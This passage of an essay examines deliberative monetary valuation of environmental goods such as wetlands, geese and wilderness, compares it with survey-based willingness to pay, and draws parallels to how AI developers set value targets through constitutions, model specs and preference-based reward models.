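# Deliberative valuation as a source of value targets for AI

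## Willingness to pay, deliberative valuation and AI value targets

Deliberative valuation is a family of methods for finding out what a public good, such as a marsh or a stretch of coast, is worth to people. Participants learn about the good and discuss it before anyone names a figure. Economists and political theorists began to propose such methods in the 1990s, in response to critics of the usual approach, a questionnaire that people answer alone. Companies that train AI models now face a similar choice when they decide which values a model should act on. If they want the public's view, they can either collect and combine individual opinions or have people deliberate first.

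### Pricing a wetland by survey

A wetland has no market price. Economists can infer part of its value from what people do, such as how far they travel to visit it. But people may also care about a wetland they will never see, and economists can't infer that value from behaviour. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, describe stated preference surveys as the only known way to estimate it. These surveys elicit willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person says they would give up for a specified change. In contingent valuation, the researcher describes one change and asks about it as a whole, often by having respondents vote for or against it at a given cost. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between bundles of features that include a cost, and the researcher uses statistics to estimate what each feature is worth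 to them.

A recent Greek survey shows the steps. Pappa and Kaliampakos (2025), in *Unveiling the Non-Market Value of a Fragile Coastal Wetland*, collected answers from 383 people living around the Amvrakikos Gulf, a nearly enclosed wetland where pollution and poor circulation have starved the deeper water of oxygen. Interviewers described a restoration programme run by an independent management body. They then asked whether the household would make a one-time payment towards it and, if so, how much. About 46% said they would pay. One of the paper's statistical models implies an average of about €116 among these people, and counting everyone else as zero gives the mean for the whole sample:

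0.462 × €116 ≈ €54

Two other analyses of the same answers gave means of €58 and €49. The area has 36,411 residents, or about 14,000 households at the Greek average of 2.6 people each. Multiplying the three means by the number of households gives totals between €690,000 and €813,000. Pappa and Kaliampakos put the value of restoration at €715,968. A government can compare a total like this with the cost of restoration.

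The mean is only one possible aggregation rule, or way of turning many individual answers into one collective answer. More than half of the Greek sample offered nothing, so the median offer was zero. The same interviews therefore give a value of about €700,000 using the mean and zero using the median.

### Complaints against the survey

The method works best if people already know what the good is worth to them, but many respondents have never thought about it and get only a few minutes to do so. Bunse, Rendon and Luque (2015) review 29 papers in *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services*, and list unformed preferences and lack of time and information among the criticisms that environmental economists themselves make. Hwang (2024), in *Subjective perceptions about benefit and cost levels in contingent valuation*, found that many people in a survey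 on restoring wetlands in Tampa Bay had assumed different benefits and costs from those stated, and that the WTP estimates were very sensitive to those assumptions.

Critics also complain that survey answers barely change with the size of the good. Burney, in *Environmental Values*, mentions that people tend to offer the same amount to preserve one species as to preserve ten. Such a figure looks more like a measure of sympathy for the cause than a price. This objection has lost some of its force, since Johnston and colleagues regard it as largely established that surveys can register size. Newer evidence is harder to interpret. In *Public willingness to pay for wetland restoration*, Boldt, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,999 people in Canada's prairie provinces. Those who thought their answer would have consequences were willing to pay an average of $368 a year to restore a tenth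 of their province's lost wetlands. The benefit per hectare fell as the restored area grew, which could reflect ordinary diminishing returns or respondents who gave little attention to the area.

Protest answers come from people who refuse to pay for reasons other than not valuing the good. Of the Greek residents who refused, 70% said the state should pay, 19.5% did not trust anyone to spend the money properly, and only 9.2% cited a low income. Pappa and Kaliampakos kept the protests in the sample as zeros. Dropping them would have raised the mean from about €54 to roughly €95, going by the paper's own percentages. Other researchers do drop them. *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice* (Spash, 2007) describes a Scottish floodplain survey in which the analysts removed 29% of responses as protests. Spash had earlier complained, in *Environmental Values*, that economists leave out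 people who refuse on principle because they think it wrong to trade nature for money at all.

Finally, WTP depends on how much money people have. A household that can spare €500 adds as much to the total as ten households that can spare €50 each, even if all eleven care equally about the marsh. Better information would not correct this neglect of social equity, which Bunse and colleagues count among the more fundamental criticisms.

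### Adding discussion

Deliberative monetary valuation (DMV) covers any method in which people discuss a good in a group before stating its monetary value, individually or as a group. Its usual model is the citizens' jury, in which 12 to 16 citizens spend a few days hearing and questioning witnesses and then recommend a course of action. Such a jury doesn't produce a price, and combining it with monetary valuation was awkward from the start. In the 1990s, a European project called VALSE ran a citizens' jury on creating wetlands in the English Fens, alongside a contingent valuation survey of the same change. The researchers had hoped to learn how group deliberation affects individual willingness to pay. Spash recalls that they ended up treating the two exercises separately because the jury's open-ended conclusions were so different from the survey's closed question.

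Researchers have since settled on a few formats. The *market stall* comes from a 2002 study of wild goose conservation in Scotland by Macmillan and colleagues. Five to twelve people meet for about an hour to hear about the project, ask questions and discuss it, then write down their WTP in confidence. They keep a diary of their thoughts for a week and return to answer again, though later studies often replaced the second meeting with a phone call. This produces a deliberated individual value, which a person states privately after group discussion.

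A *valuation workshop* combines a citizens' jury with a choice experiment. In the study by Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley that named the format, two groups of twelve people met three times, a few days apart. At each meeting they chose between the same kinds of bundles. They chose for themselves at the first meeting, individually but on behalf of the community at the second, and as a group, by majority vote, at the third.

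The *value jury*, which Brown, Peterson and Tonn proposed in 1995, differs most from a survey. Randomly selected jurors become well informed and then recommend a policy or set a figure, such as the damages a polluter should pay, that reflects the interests of society at large. They settle on that figure as a group, by consensus or vote. An Australian panel of thirteen came close to this design. Its members had to say how high a levy for national parks could go before the public of New South Wales would be no better off than with no change. They arrived at two amounts and voted between them.

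Most studies are more modest than the jury model suggests. Among the 18 applications that Bunse and colleagues reviewed, market stall sessions lasted one or two hours, only two studies let participants question witnesses, and only three had groups decide the values. Eight years later, *Deliberately vague or vaguely deliberative* (Wanek, Bartkowski and colleagues, 2023) still found no agreed standards for study design.

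This is partly because researchers want different things from the discussion. Lo and Spash (2013), in *Deliberative monetary valuation*, distinguish two aims. Preference economisation uses deliberation to make individual preferences better informed and more stable. Preference moralisation uses it to bring out judgements about what is right for everyone, beyond self-interest. Wanek and colleagues found only some trends in the designs used for each aim, and a great deal of variety among designs with the same aim.

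### Who states the value, and who pays

Spash sorts the results of DMV by whether an individual or the group states the value, and by whether each person or society as a whole pays the amount. The sums in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Payment by each person | Payment by society |
|---|---|---|
| **An individual states it** | Charitable contribution ("I would give €50 for the marsh") | Expressed social WTP ("I think the region should spend €700,000") |
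| **The group states it** | Fair price ("Each household should be asked for €50") | Arbitrated social WTP ("We agree that the region should spend €700,000") |

Individual willingness to pay (WTP), fair price and social WTP are answers to different questions, even when the arithmetic looks similar. Multiplying a €50 fair price by 14,000 households gives €700,000, but that is not the sum of what each household would be willing to pay. Some households might be willing to pay nothing and still agree that €50 is fair. An old argument in the field, that people judge differently as consumers and as citizens, depends on this difference. Social WTP is already a total, so it is not multiplied by the number of households.

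The label "charitable contribution" is contentious. Most researchers who collect individual values after discussion believe they are measuring ordinary WTP, only better informed, but Spash doubts this. In the goose study, the offers people made after a week's reflection were associated with their attitudes to geese, membership of environmental groups and household size, and the model did not include income. Macmillan and colleagues had worried that participants with time to think would work out a "fair" donation instead of their maximum, and wanted moderators to discourage this. Dietz and colleagues offer a third interpretation, in which discussion leads people to think like policy analysts, considering side effects and feasibility.

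Spash also found that nearly all the theorists argued for arbitrated social WTP, while nearly all the experiments had produced individual payments. Such experiments can provide some evidence of how discussion changes private answers, but only weak evidence for or against letting a group decide.

### Information, discussion and joint decision

Someone who gives a different figure after a valuation workshop than they gave in a survey may have changed it because they learned facts, heard other people's reasons, or had to settle on one answer with the group. "Deliberation" usually means all three at once, but they can easily be separated. A leaflet can inform people who never meet, and people can talk for hours and then answer in private. A joint decision can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. For example, most people in the Greek sample offered nothing, so a group with the same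 makeup might well vote down any payment, even though the mean offer was €54.

*The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values* (Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues, 2016) uses a staged design that separates some of these effects. The researchers asked British divers and sea anglers how much they would donate, from £0 to £40, to protect hypothetical marine sites. Respondents first stated their willingness to pay (WTP) alone in an online survey, and 95 of them later attended four-hour workshops. The workshops began with about 40 minutes of presentation and discussion about marine life and protected areas. Each participant then stated an individual WTP, and the group agreed or voted on a fair price. In a second 40-minute session, participants told stories about places that mattered to them and discussed their broader values, then answered both questions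 again. This produced five sets of answers, which let the researchers compare individual with group values and the first session with the second.

Even here, some effects cannot be separated. The first session combined information with discussion, so a change after it could come from either. Individuals also said how much they were willing to donate, whereas groups said what would be a fair donation to ask of divers and anglers. A gap between their answers could therefore reflect the wording as much as the act of deciding together. A 2011 study by Szabó suggests a way to separate these two effects, since it asked people individually for a fair price that everybody should pay.

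Other designs focus on either information or discussion. In Nigeria, Urama and Hodge gave people five one-hour lessons on the harms linked to irrigation schemes and then repeated the survey, which comes close to testing information alone. In Iceland, Lienhoop and MacMillan tried to isolate discussion by giving survey respondents and group members the same information and amount of time. Spash doubts that they succeeded. The group sessions varied in length, and participants bring their own information to a discussion, which experimenters can't hold constant.

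### Value targets in AI training

A language model first learns by predicting text, and can then produce many kinds of answer, including harmful ones. To train it further, a developer needs a value target, which is the statement, ranking or data that specifies which behaviour to train the model towards.

Some value targets are documents, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which covers topics including conflicting instructions, sensitive topics and honesty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as partly a target to train models towards and evaluate them against.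 *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow it.

The other common kind of target is a reward model, a second model that scores answers. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same request and records which they prefer. The developer then fits a score *r* for each answer so that differences in score predict the choices, typically with this formula:

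P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

This is a form of polling, in the sense that it collects individual answers without discussion among respondents and combines them by an aggregation rule, here the fitting procedure. The 30% who preferred B never hear why the others chose A or get to explain their own choice, and their reasons affect the score only by making the gap smaller. The method looks much like a choice experiment, in which researchers also infer hidden values from repeated choices between alternatives, often with the same family of statistical models. One difference is that the AI version has no price in it, so a rich rater's choice counts no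 more than a poor one's. Influence depends instead on whom the developer hires and how many pairs each person rates.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. They also note that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and models that act as judges. When a model ranks answers against a written constitution, public opinion has to enter earlier, when people draft the constitution. A poll can supply public opinion at that stage too, as in Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic experiment that built a constitution from principles that members of the public had voted on.

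A developer who wants a model to reflect the public's values has two broad options. It can ask many people what they think now and combine their answers. Or it can gather a smaller group, inform them, let them argue, and perhaps require them to agree on something, which costs much more per person. Economists have spent decades trying the second option to value marshes, geese and rivers. Is there good evidence from their work that it gives a better answer, and if so, which part of the process makes it better?

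## Why a group's agreed value may differ from the sum of individual values

Suppose five people live beside a degraded marsh. In private interviews, they state their willingness to pay (WTP) to restore it: €0, €0, €10, €20 and €70. The sum is €100, the mean €20 and the median €10. The five then meet and agree that a fair price is €15 each, a total of €75.

The figures differ because they are answers to different questions. The €100 is the most the five would give up between them, while the €75 is what they think the village may rightly ask of its residents if everyone pays the same. Nobody at the meeting learned a new fact about the marsh, and if the interviewer asked the same question the next morning, all five could truthfully repeat their earlier answers.

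The choice of question can decide whether the restoration goes ahead. If the work costs €90, it passes a test based on summed WTP but fails one based on the fair price. The example doesn't show which test a council should use, and another five people with the same private values might have agreed on €5 or €25 instead of €15. Anyone who prefers the group's figure needs a reason to think the group answered a better question, or answered it better. Critics of cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's summed benefits with its costs, have offered several such reasons.

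### Consumers and citizens

The best-known reason comes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them wanted to visit the wilderness, and many would happily have gone to the resort. Yet nearly all thought building it would be wrong.

For Sagoff, the students had a preference as consumers and a judgement as citizens. A preference concerns what someone wants and needs no justification. A judgement concerns what the community should do, so it can be mistaken, and people defend it with reasons. Sagoff considers it a category mistake to measure a judgement by what its holder would pay. A court would make the same mistake if it settled a case by asking how much each side would pay to win.

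An economist can reply that willingness to pay covers anything a person cares about, including ethics. A student who thinks the resort is wrong might pay something to prevent it, and a stated preference survey would record that amount. This is a fair answer to the Mineral King story, which compares people's holiday plans with their political opinions. It is a weaker answer to the charge of a category mistake, because the survey would still weigh the student's opinion by the size of the payment and leave out the argument behind it.

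Sagoff's distinction doesn't require a meeting, though, because a researcher can use a questionnaire to ask each person alone what everybody should pay. When Sagoff turned to deliberation in 1998, the proposal allowed three of the four outcomes in Spash's classification, all except a total for society that the group agrees on. Spash complains that Sagoff left the relation between these outcomes very unclear and even hinted that they might not be comparable.

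In a 1997 essay, Michael Jacobs argued that procedures for finding out people's values also shape the values they express. An interviewer who asks a person alone for a sum of money invites a private answer, while a jury that must give its reasons in public invites arguments that other people could accept. Jacobs thought the jury was better suited to valuing the environment, because everyone shares it. *Valuation of ecosystem services and social choice* (Sy, Figuières and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible mechanism, which is that people who expect to defend a preference in public have an incentive to drop the parts they can't defend.

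The idea appealed to ecological economists, who already believed that institutions influence what people want. Zografos and Howarth (2010), in *Deliberative Ecological Economics for Sustainability Governance*, trace much of its appeal to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas contrasted instrumental action, in which people pursue goals they already have, with communicative action, in which they try to reach an understanding and may revise their views in the process. Cost-benefit analysis fits the instrumental model because it takes preferences as given and is used to find the best way to satisfy them.

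If every procedure shapes the answers people give, as Jacobs argues, then the village meeting shaped the €75 just as the interviews shaped the €100, and the gap between them is not evidence that either figure is distorted. Anyone who favors the meeting has to argue that public reasoning is the right influence on a public decision.

### Aggregation by mutual consent

Another argument starts from fairness. Suppose the restoration costs €75 and the council charges each resident €15. By their own private valuations, the five residents have net gains of −€15, −€15, −€5, €5 and €55. These total €25, so the project passes a cost-benefit test even though it leaves three of the five worse off. The usual defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the test doesn't require them to do so.

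Wilson and Howarth (2002), in *Discourse-based valuation of ecosystem services*, proposed group deliberation as a way to establish fair outcomes. In a passage that Spash quotes, they defined social fairness in terms of a deliberative forum that protects participants from uncompensated harms and gives them a common set of rights or capabilities. They drew on Habermas and on John Rawls, who held that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Such a forum would have to compensate the three losing residents or give them reasons to accept the loss, rather than simply outvote them.

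Four years later, Howarth and Wilson (2006) analyzed such a forum in *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation*, drawing partly on cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how people divide the gains from an agreement. They concluded that when a group's choices need everyone's consent, the values it reaches may differ systematically from the sum of individual values used in cost-benefit analysis. A small model of the village, different from theirs, illustrates how this can happen.

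Let *w*ᵢ be the most that resident *i* would pay, and let *n* be the number of residents. Cost-benefit analysis values the restoration at the sum:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = €100

Now suppose that everyone must pay the same amount *p* and that any resident can veto the plan. Residents who think only of themselves will consent if *p* is no more than their own *w*ᵢ. The resident with the lowest WTP therefore sets the limit, and the most the group can agree to pay is:

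*n* × min(*w*ᵢ) = 5 × €0 = €0

Next, reverse the starting point. The marsh is healthy, the residents have a right to keep it, and a developer offers each of them the same compensation for draining it. Assume for simplicity that people would accept, for the loss of the marsh, the same sum that they would pay to keep it. Now the resident who cares most sets the limit, and the least the developer can offer is:

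*n* × max(*w*ᵢ) = 5 × €70 = €350

Unless all the residents have the same WTP, the sum falls between these two results. With equal shares and a veto for everyone, a group will therefore value gaining something at less than the sum and losing it at more. Its answer depends heavily on who holds the rights at the start, which matters less in cost-benefit analysis.

The gap closes if residents can pay different amounts. All five could consent to any plan that charges each of them no more than their own *w*ᵢ, and such plans can raise up to €100. If the work costs €75, the residents have a gain of €25 to share. Nash bargaining, a standard solution in cooperative game theory, picks the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. When money can move freely between people, each person gains the same amount, here €5. The residents would then pay −€5, −€5, €5, €15 and €65, so the two who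 don't care about the marsh would each receive €5 for their consent. This plan depends on honest answers, and the last resident could pay less by understating her value.

The table compares these procedures with the fair price. It also includes a majority vote because Spash found that theorists who aim for consensus generally accept a vote as a fallback.

| Procedure | Amount per resident | Total |
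|---|---|---|
| Adding up private WTP | Each person's own maximum | €100 |
| Equal charge, self-interested residents, all must consent | €0 | €0 |
| Equal charge, self-interested residents, majority vote | €10 | €50 |
| Equal compensation for losing the marsh, all must consent | €70 received | €350 |
| Agreed fair price | €15 | €75 |

None of the self-interested procedures produces €15. The first three residents would each pay more than the marsh is worth to them, and any one of them could have refused. If they agreed freely, they must have applied some standard other than their own interest. Or they may have given in to their neighbours, and an observer can't tell which happened from the figure alone.

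### Principles and particular places

So far the residents' private values have stayed fixed. Jasper Kenter explains how discussion might change them even without new facts. Kenter distinguishes between transcendental and contextual values. Transcendental values are the principles and life goals that people carry from one situation to another, such as honesty, security or living in harmony with nature. Contextual values are opinions about how much something matters in a given case, such as how much this marsh is worth to this village. WTP is one way to express a contextual value in money.

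In *The Deliberative Value Formation model*, Kenter, Reed and Fazey treat discussion as the way to form values that people don't yet have. Discussion is meant to help people connect what they care about in general with the case in front of them. The first resident, who answered €0, knows that the marsh slows floods and cares a great deal about his neighbours' safety. But when the interviewer called, he thought only about whether he ever goes birdwatching. A conversation about what matters in the village could lead him to see that the marsh helps keep his neighbours safe. The storytelling session in the marine workshops described in the previous section had this purpose.

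If, as Sagoff argues, people hold consumer preferences alongside citizen judgements, a resident's private willingness to pay can stay the same after a discussion while the group settles on another figure. If discussion instead helps people connect principles with cases, their private willingness to pay should change too. Researchers can check this by asking for individual values again after the discussion.

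Someone who reflects carefully on how harmony with nature applies to the marsh may become surer that the marsh matters, but the principle doesn't favour €50 over €5. Bartkowski and Lienhoop (2016) face the same difficulty in *Beyond rationality, towards reasonableness*, where they borrow a similar idea from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proposed that people rank their own preference rankings, as when a smoker would prefer not to want cigarettes. Bartkowski and Lienhoop see these rankings of rankings as a way to express deeper preferences that a person's present circumstances hold back. Discussion could plausibly bring such preferences out, but participants would still have to turn them into euros.

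### Agreement and plural values

Kenter's residents might become clearer about their principles and find that they disagree. Alex Lo and Clive Spash think that much of the field has paid too little attention to this possibility. Alongside preference economisation and preference moralisation, they set out a third aim, preference democratisation, which is to have people express and consider different kinds of value through discussion, without expecting those values to merge.

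Lo and Spash object that the other two aims both push people towards a single standard. Economisation turns every concern into a personal WTP, while under moralisation participants are expected to leave their particular standpoints behind and converge on one impartial answer. If someone holds the marsh sacred, or their family has always grazed cattle there, the group may then treat this attachment as a bias to overcome. Zografos and Howarth report a related concern from research on planning, where the search for shared values has sometimes silenced values it was supposed to bring out.

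A group can still act without agreeing on values. Bartkowski and Lienhoop describe a 2013 proposal by Lo to base deliberative monetary valuation on what the political theorist John Dryzek calls a workable agreement, in which people accept a course of action for different reasons. In the village, one resident might accept €15 because of the floods, another for the herons, and a third because equal shares seem decent. The €15 would reflect a real agreement about what to do, but it would not measure any single value they all hold.

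Hugh Ward supported valuation by jury, but Spash reports his warning that a drive for consensus can be coercive and that a failure to agree can be an important social fact. Suppose the second resident's €0 was a protest against pricing the marsh at all. If she blocks agreement at the meeting and explains why, the council learns that her €0 was a moral objection rather than a sign of indifference. Ward thought that conventional surveys hide such differences because they assume everyone is willing to trade one good against another, roughly as a utilitarian would.

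The philosopher Alan Holland, whom Spash also quotes, goes further and calls consensus over values close to a contradiction in terms. He argues that values involve commitment, and that a commitment people give up when guided by a skilled facilitator was hardly a commitment. This seems too strong, since people sometimes give up a commitment because they have heard a good argument against it. But Holland is right that a community can make decisions without agreeing on values. The drawback of Ward's approach is that a council that needed a figure may get an account of a disagreement instead.

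### What the agreed sum means

Economists define the €70 that the last resident would pay precisely, as the loss of money that would exactly cancel out her gain from the restored marsh. The €15 has no such definition. Bartkowski and Lienhoop, who favour private answers after discussion, say that studies of social WTP have moved so far from economic theory that they generally lack a consistent basis for interpreting their results.

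Suppose the village residents agreed on €15 each because they knew the restoration would cost €75 and thought it fair to split the bill equally. Had the work cost €50, they would have agreed on €10. Because their figure depends on the cost, it can't be used to test whether the restoration is worth that cost. The group could avoid this by setting a figure before anyone mentions the cost, but many people will find it hard to name a fair charge without knowing what the money has to cover.

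Defenders of deliberation reply that the €100 also contains an ethical judgement, though one that economists have agreed on in advance. Each private WTP has a clear meaning for the person who states it, but adding the figures together assumes that a euro counts the same whether a rich or a poor resident gives it up. Ward wanted juries to discuss openly how to weigh such differences. Economists can also apply weights for income, but someone still has to choose them.

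Whether the €15 measures anyone's welfare depends partly on why people agreed to it. Bartkowski and Lienhoop draw on Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy when the good of others makes them better off, and from commitment when they do what they think is their duty, even if it makes them worse off. If the first resident pays €15 from sympathy, he gains something from the marsh, and an economist can count that gain. If he pays from commitment, he is paying what he thinks he owes, and it would be wrong to count the payment as a benefit to him.

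Bartkowski and Lienhoop doubt that duty and self-interest are so sharply distinct. Others may exclude a person who shirks a duty, so doing one's duty can serve one's long-term interest. On that view, a broad enough idea of self-interest could cover much of what happens at the meeting. It would also make WTP less informative, because the same €15 might reflect enjoyment of the marsh or fear of the neighbours' disapproval.

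Another objection is that deliberation can lead to double counting. Suppose three residents offer €10, €20 and €70 for a marsh, each based on their own enjoyment of it. After a discussion, the third resident raises her offer to €100 to include her neighbours' enjoyment. The total rises from €100 to €130, but the extra €30 was already counted in her neighbours' offers. Bartkowski and Lienhoop list this among mainstream economists' objections to deliberative methods, since hearing other people's views may lead participants to include social needs in their answers.

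The double-counting objection applies when an analyst adds up individual answers, but not when the group sets a total for society as a whole and the analyst uses only that total. The objection applies again if a cost-benefit report lists the jury's €75 next to a separate estimate of what the marsh is worth to walkers, because the jurors have probably already considered walkers. Including concern for people not yet born isn't double counting, because those people haven't been surveyed themselves.

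### The rule inside the discussion

Mainstream economists and some supporters of deliberation have reason to doubt the claim, often made by advocates of a socially agreed figure, that it avoids aggregation. Bartkowski and Lienhoop point out that Lo's proposal treats unanimity as desirable but not essential, and leaves it unclear how to combine people's preferences when they don't all agree. The choice of method can greatly change the result. In the village table, the same self-interested residents produce a total of €0 under a unanimity rule and €50 under a majority vote.

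Sy, Howarth and colleagues assume that every deliberative process contains an aggregation rule, stated or not, and they recommend making it explicit. They tried this with residents near the Palavas lagoons in southern France. After about an hour of lectures, participants individually assessed 20 benefits of the lagoons, such as flood protection and birdwatching, under two rules. In a points method, each person ranked the six most important benefits and the researchers added up the scores. In *majority judgement*, each person graded every benefit on a five-step scale from "high priority" to "not a priority", and the researchers took the median grade. Small groups then discussed the list and agreed on joint answers in both formats.

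The researchers compared each group's joint ranking with the ranking they had calculated from its members' earlier answers. Among the six benefits each group finally ranked highest, an average of 69% changed rank under the points method and 31% under majority judgement, based on the paper's figures for each group. In one group, 83% changed under the points method and none under majority judgement. The apparent effect of discussion therefore depended on the rule used.

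This comparison included only six groups, with 31 people in all, and majority judgement may have missed some changes. Two groups gave all six benefits the same grade, so a five-step scale may be too coarse to register small shifts. The design also can't show whether individuals changed their minds, because nobody answered alone after the discussion. Sy and colleagues excluded two other groups that had failed to reach agreement, one of which had switched to voting to save time.

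Discussion may nevertheless make the choice of rule less important. Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three residents compare plans A, B and C for the marsh. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. Miller (2003) argues that discussion tends to make preferences *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it. For example, if the residents come to see the choice as how much of the marsh to flood, the plans can be ordered from least to most flooding. The median resident's favourite will then beat every other plan in a head-to-head vote.

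Miller adds that a deliberating group may be able to choose a decision rule to suit the issue, though someone still has to choose that rule. The danger of circular majorities is small when a group is setting one equal charge, because amounts of money already run in order from low to high. It is greater when a group has to rank 20 different benefits, as the residents at Palavas did, because no single scale connects flood protection with birdwatching.

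## Experiments on how discussion changes what individuals say they would pay

Several research teams have tested whether discussion changes individuals' willingness to pay (WTP) by holding group meetings and then asking participants individually how much they would pay. Some teams compared the answers with a survey of people who had not attended a meeting, which can mislead if meeting participants differ from survey respondents. Other teams asked the same people before and after the discussion. This avoids that problem, but people may also change their answers just because they have had longer to think.

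### Lower offers for geese, higher offers for wilderness

Wild geese that winter in Scotland graze on pasture and young crops, and the government was paying farmers compensation. MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002), in *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*, wanted to know whether the public valued the geese enough to justify the cost. Interviewers questioned 251 people at home, and another 52 met in eight small groups called market stalls. Both samples answered the same questionnaire, which asked how much extra tax their household would pay each year for ten years. For each amount on a list, people chose an answer on a five-step scale from "definitely pay" to "definitely not pay".

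The researchers compared the groups with 51 interviewees who had seen the same list, running from £0.75 to £220. These are the mean amounts per household per year:

| | Interviews | Groups, first meeting | Groups, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would definitely pay** | £15.29 | £3.67 | £4.49 |
| **Would probably pay** | £23.02 | £12.83 | £8.79 |

Overall, MacMillan and colleagues found that the interview estimates were 3.5 times as high as the group estimates. They couldn't check either against real payments. But earlier studies had found that people usually say they would pay two to ten times what they do pay, so the group estimates may be closer to what people would really pay.

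The effect of discussion on the drop is hard to separate from the other differences between the groups and the interviews. Group participants had an hour or two instead of a few minutes, a folder of information, and a week to think and talk to their families. They also wrote their answers down and sealed them in an envelope, while interviewees answered aloud. One man lowered his offer for a reason that may have had nothing to do with the meetings. He had watched a television programme about endangered tigers in India and decided that the tigers mattered more to him than geese.

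Between the two meetings, 37% of participants changed the maximum they said they would definitely pay; 20% raised it and 17% lowered it. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.59. MacMillan and colleagues cite correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 from older studies that simply repeated a survey weeks or months later. The participants' answers therefore changed about as much as answers tend to change between repeated surveys.

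Lienhoop and MacMillan (2007), in *Contingent Valuation*, tried to isolate the effect of discussion by keeping information and time the same between group meetings and interviews. They asked people about planned hydroelectric schemes in an Icelandic wilderness. People who welcomed the schemes stated their WTP for benefits such as new roads and recreation on the reservoirs. People who preferred the wilderness stated their willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest compensation they would take for losing it. Both payments and compensation would come through changes in household expenses, such as electricity bills. Six group meetings drew 53 people, and the researchers interviewed another 62 in parks and airport waiting areas.

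This time the groups gave higher figures, with a mean willingness to pay of about €243, compared with €73 in the interviews. Mean willingness to accept compensation was about €8,900 in the groups and €980 in the interviews, but the medians were only €570 and €290, so a few very large claims account for most of the difference in means. The comparison for willingness to pay is clearer, but it includes only 31 people across both samples.

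The attempt to hold information constant only partly worked. Everyone received the same folder, but many interviewees only leafed through it, while group members read it carefully and then learned more from each other. Lienhoop and MacMillan themselves suggest that this extra information may explain the higher figures. The setting differed too. Group members had agreed to come to a university and received €20 to €25 for coming, whereas a stranger had approached the interviewees in a public place.

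Lienhoop and MacMillan propose that familiarity explains why offers fell for geese and rose for wilderness. Scottish interviewees, they suggest, already knew about geese and answered confidently, while Icelandic interviewees faced a complicated and unfamiliar plan and kept their figures low to be safe. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the goose paper, which had presented goose conservation as a typical *unfamiliar* policy. The researchers also came up with this explanation after seeing the results. A proper test would vary how familiar people are with the good to find out whether that changes the direction of the effect.

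### Asking the same people twice

Urama and Hodge ran the same contingent valuation survey in south-eastern Nigeria before and after a series of workshops (*Participatory Environmental Education and Willingness to Pay for River Basin Management*, 2006). Willingness to pay for a river basin management scheme rose, and the estimates became more precise. The workshops consisted largely of lessons, so information alone could explain the rise. But participants also helped to frame the survey's scenario, so some of the increase could reflect attachment to a plan they had worked on.

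By contrast, the British divers and sea anglers whom Kenter and colleagues studied privately offered less to protect marine sites in the workshops than in the online survey. They already knew the sea well. Over two-thirds of the divers in the survey had made at least 200 dives, and the anglers had fished for an average of 32 years. Together with the Nigerian result, this fits the idea that discussion raises offers for unfamiliar goods and lowers them for familiar ones. But the workshops took place three to five months after the survey, and before participants gave their last private figure, they had agreed or voted on a group figure for other sites, which may have guided them.

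Aanesen, Armstrong and Van Rensburg (2021), in *Do we choose differently after a discussion?*, ran a choice experiment in Ireland in which participants chose individually between options, discussed them, and then chose individually again. On average, their preferences changed and their choices became more consistent. Erratic choices make estimates of what each feature is worth less precise. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since people often get better at an unfamiliar task when they repeat it.

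The Irish participants who had been most certain of their first choices changed more than the others, which surprised the researchers. If discussion mainly helps people without a settled view to form one, the uncertain participants should have changed most. The Nigerian workshops fit that pattern, since perceptions changed most among people with the least schooling, whom Urama and Hodge took to have weakly formed preferences. In Ireland, discussion seems to have done more than help undecided people form a view. People with firm opinions may have heard reasons to change their minds, or they may have been confident because they had not yet noticed the difficulties.

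### The same amount for different reasons

In *How Deliberation Affects Stated Willingness to Pay* (2009), Dietz, Stern and Dan asked people what they would pay to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Some answered after a structured group discussion and others in a survey without one. To stop a few people from dominating the discussion, the researchers had each group member write down the factors that mattered to them before the group discussed all the factors.

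Discussion had no effect on mean or median willingness to pay, but it changed what people thought about. Group members considered more issues than survey respondents did, and some issues came up more often and others less. Survey respondents thought about the kinds of things that matter when a charity asks for money, while group members focused on how to judge a public policy.

This complicates Spash's suggestion that private offers after discussion are charitable contributions, because in this experiment the people who treated the question like an appeal from a charity were those who had not discussed the issue. The result also shows that an unchanged average is weak evidence that discussion did nothing. Two people can both offer €50, one because they usually give that much to good causes and the other because they think it a reasonable price for a policy that would work. However, a government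 that needs only the total would have gained nothing from the meetings, since the benefit of hearing better reasons depends on somebody recording and using them.

### Paying for renewable energy in Texas

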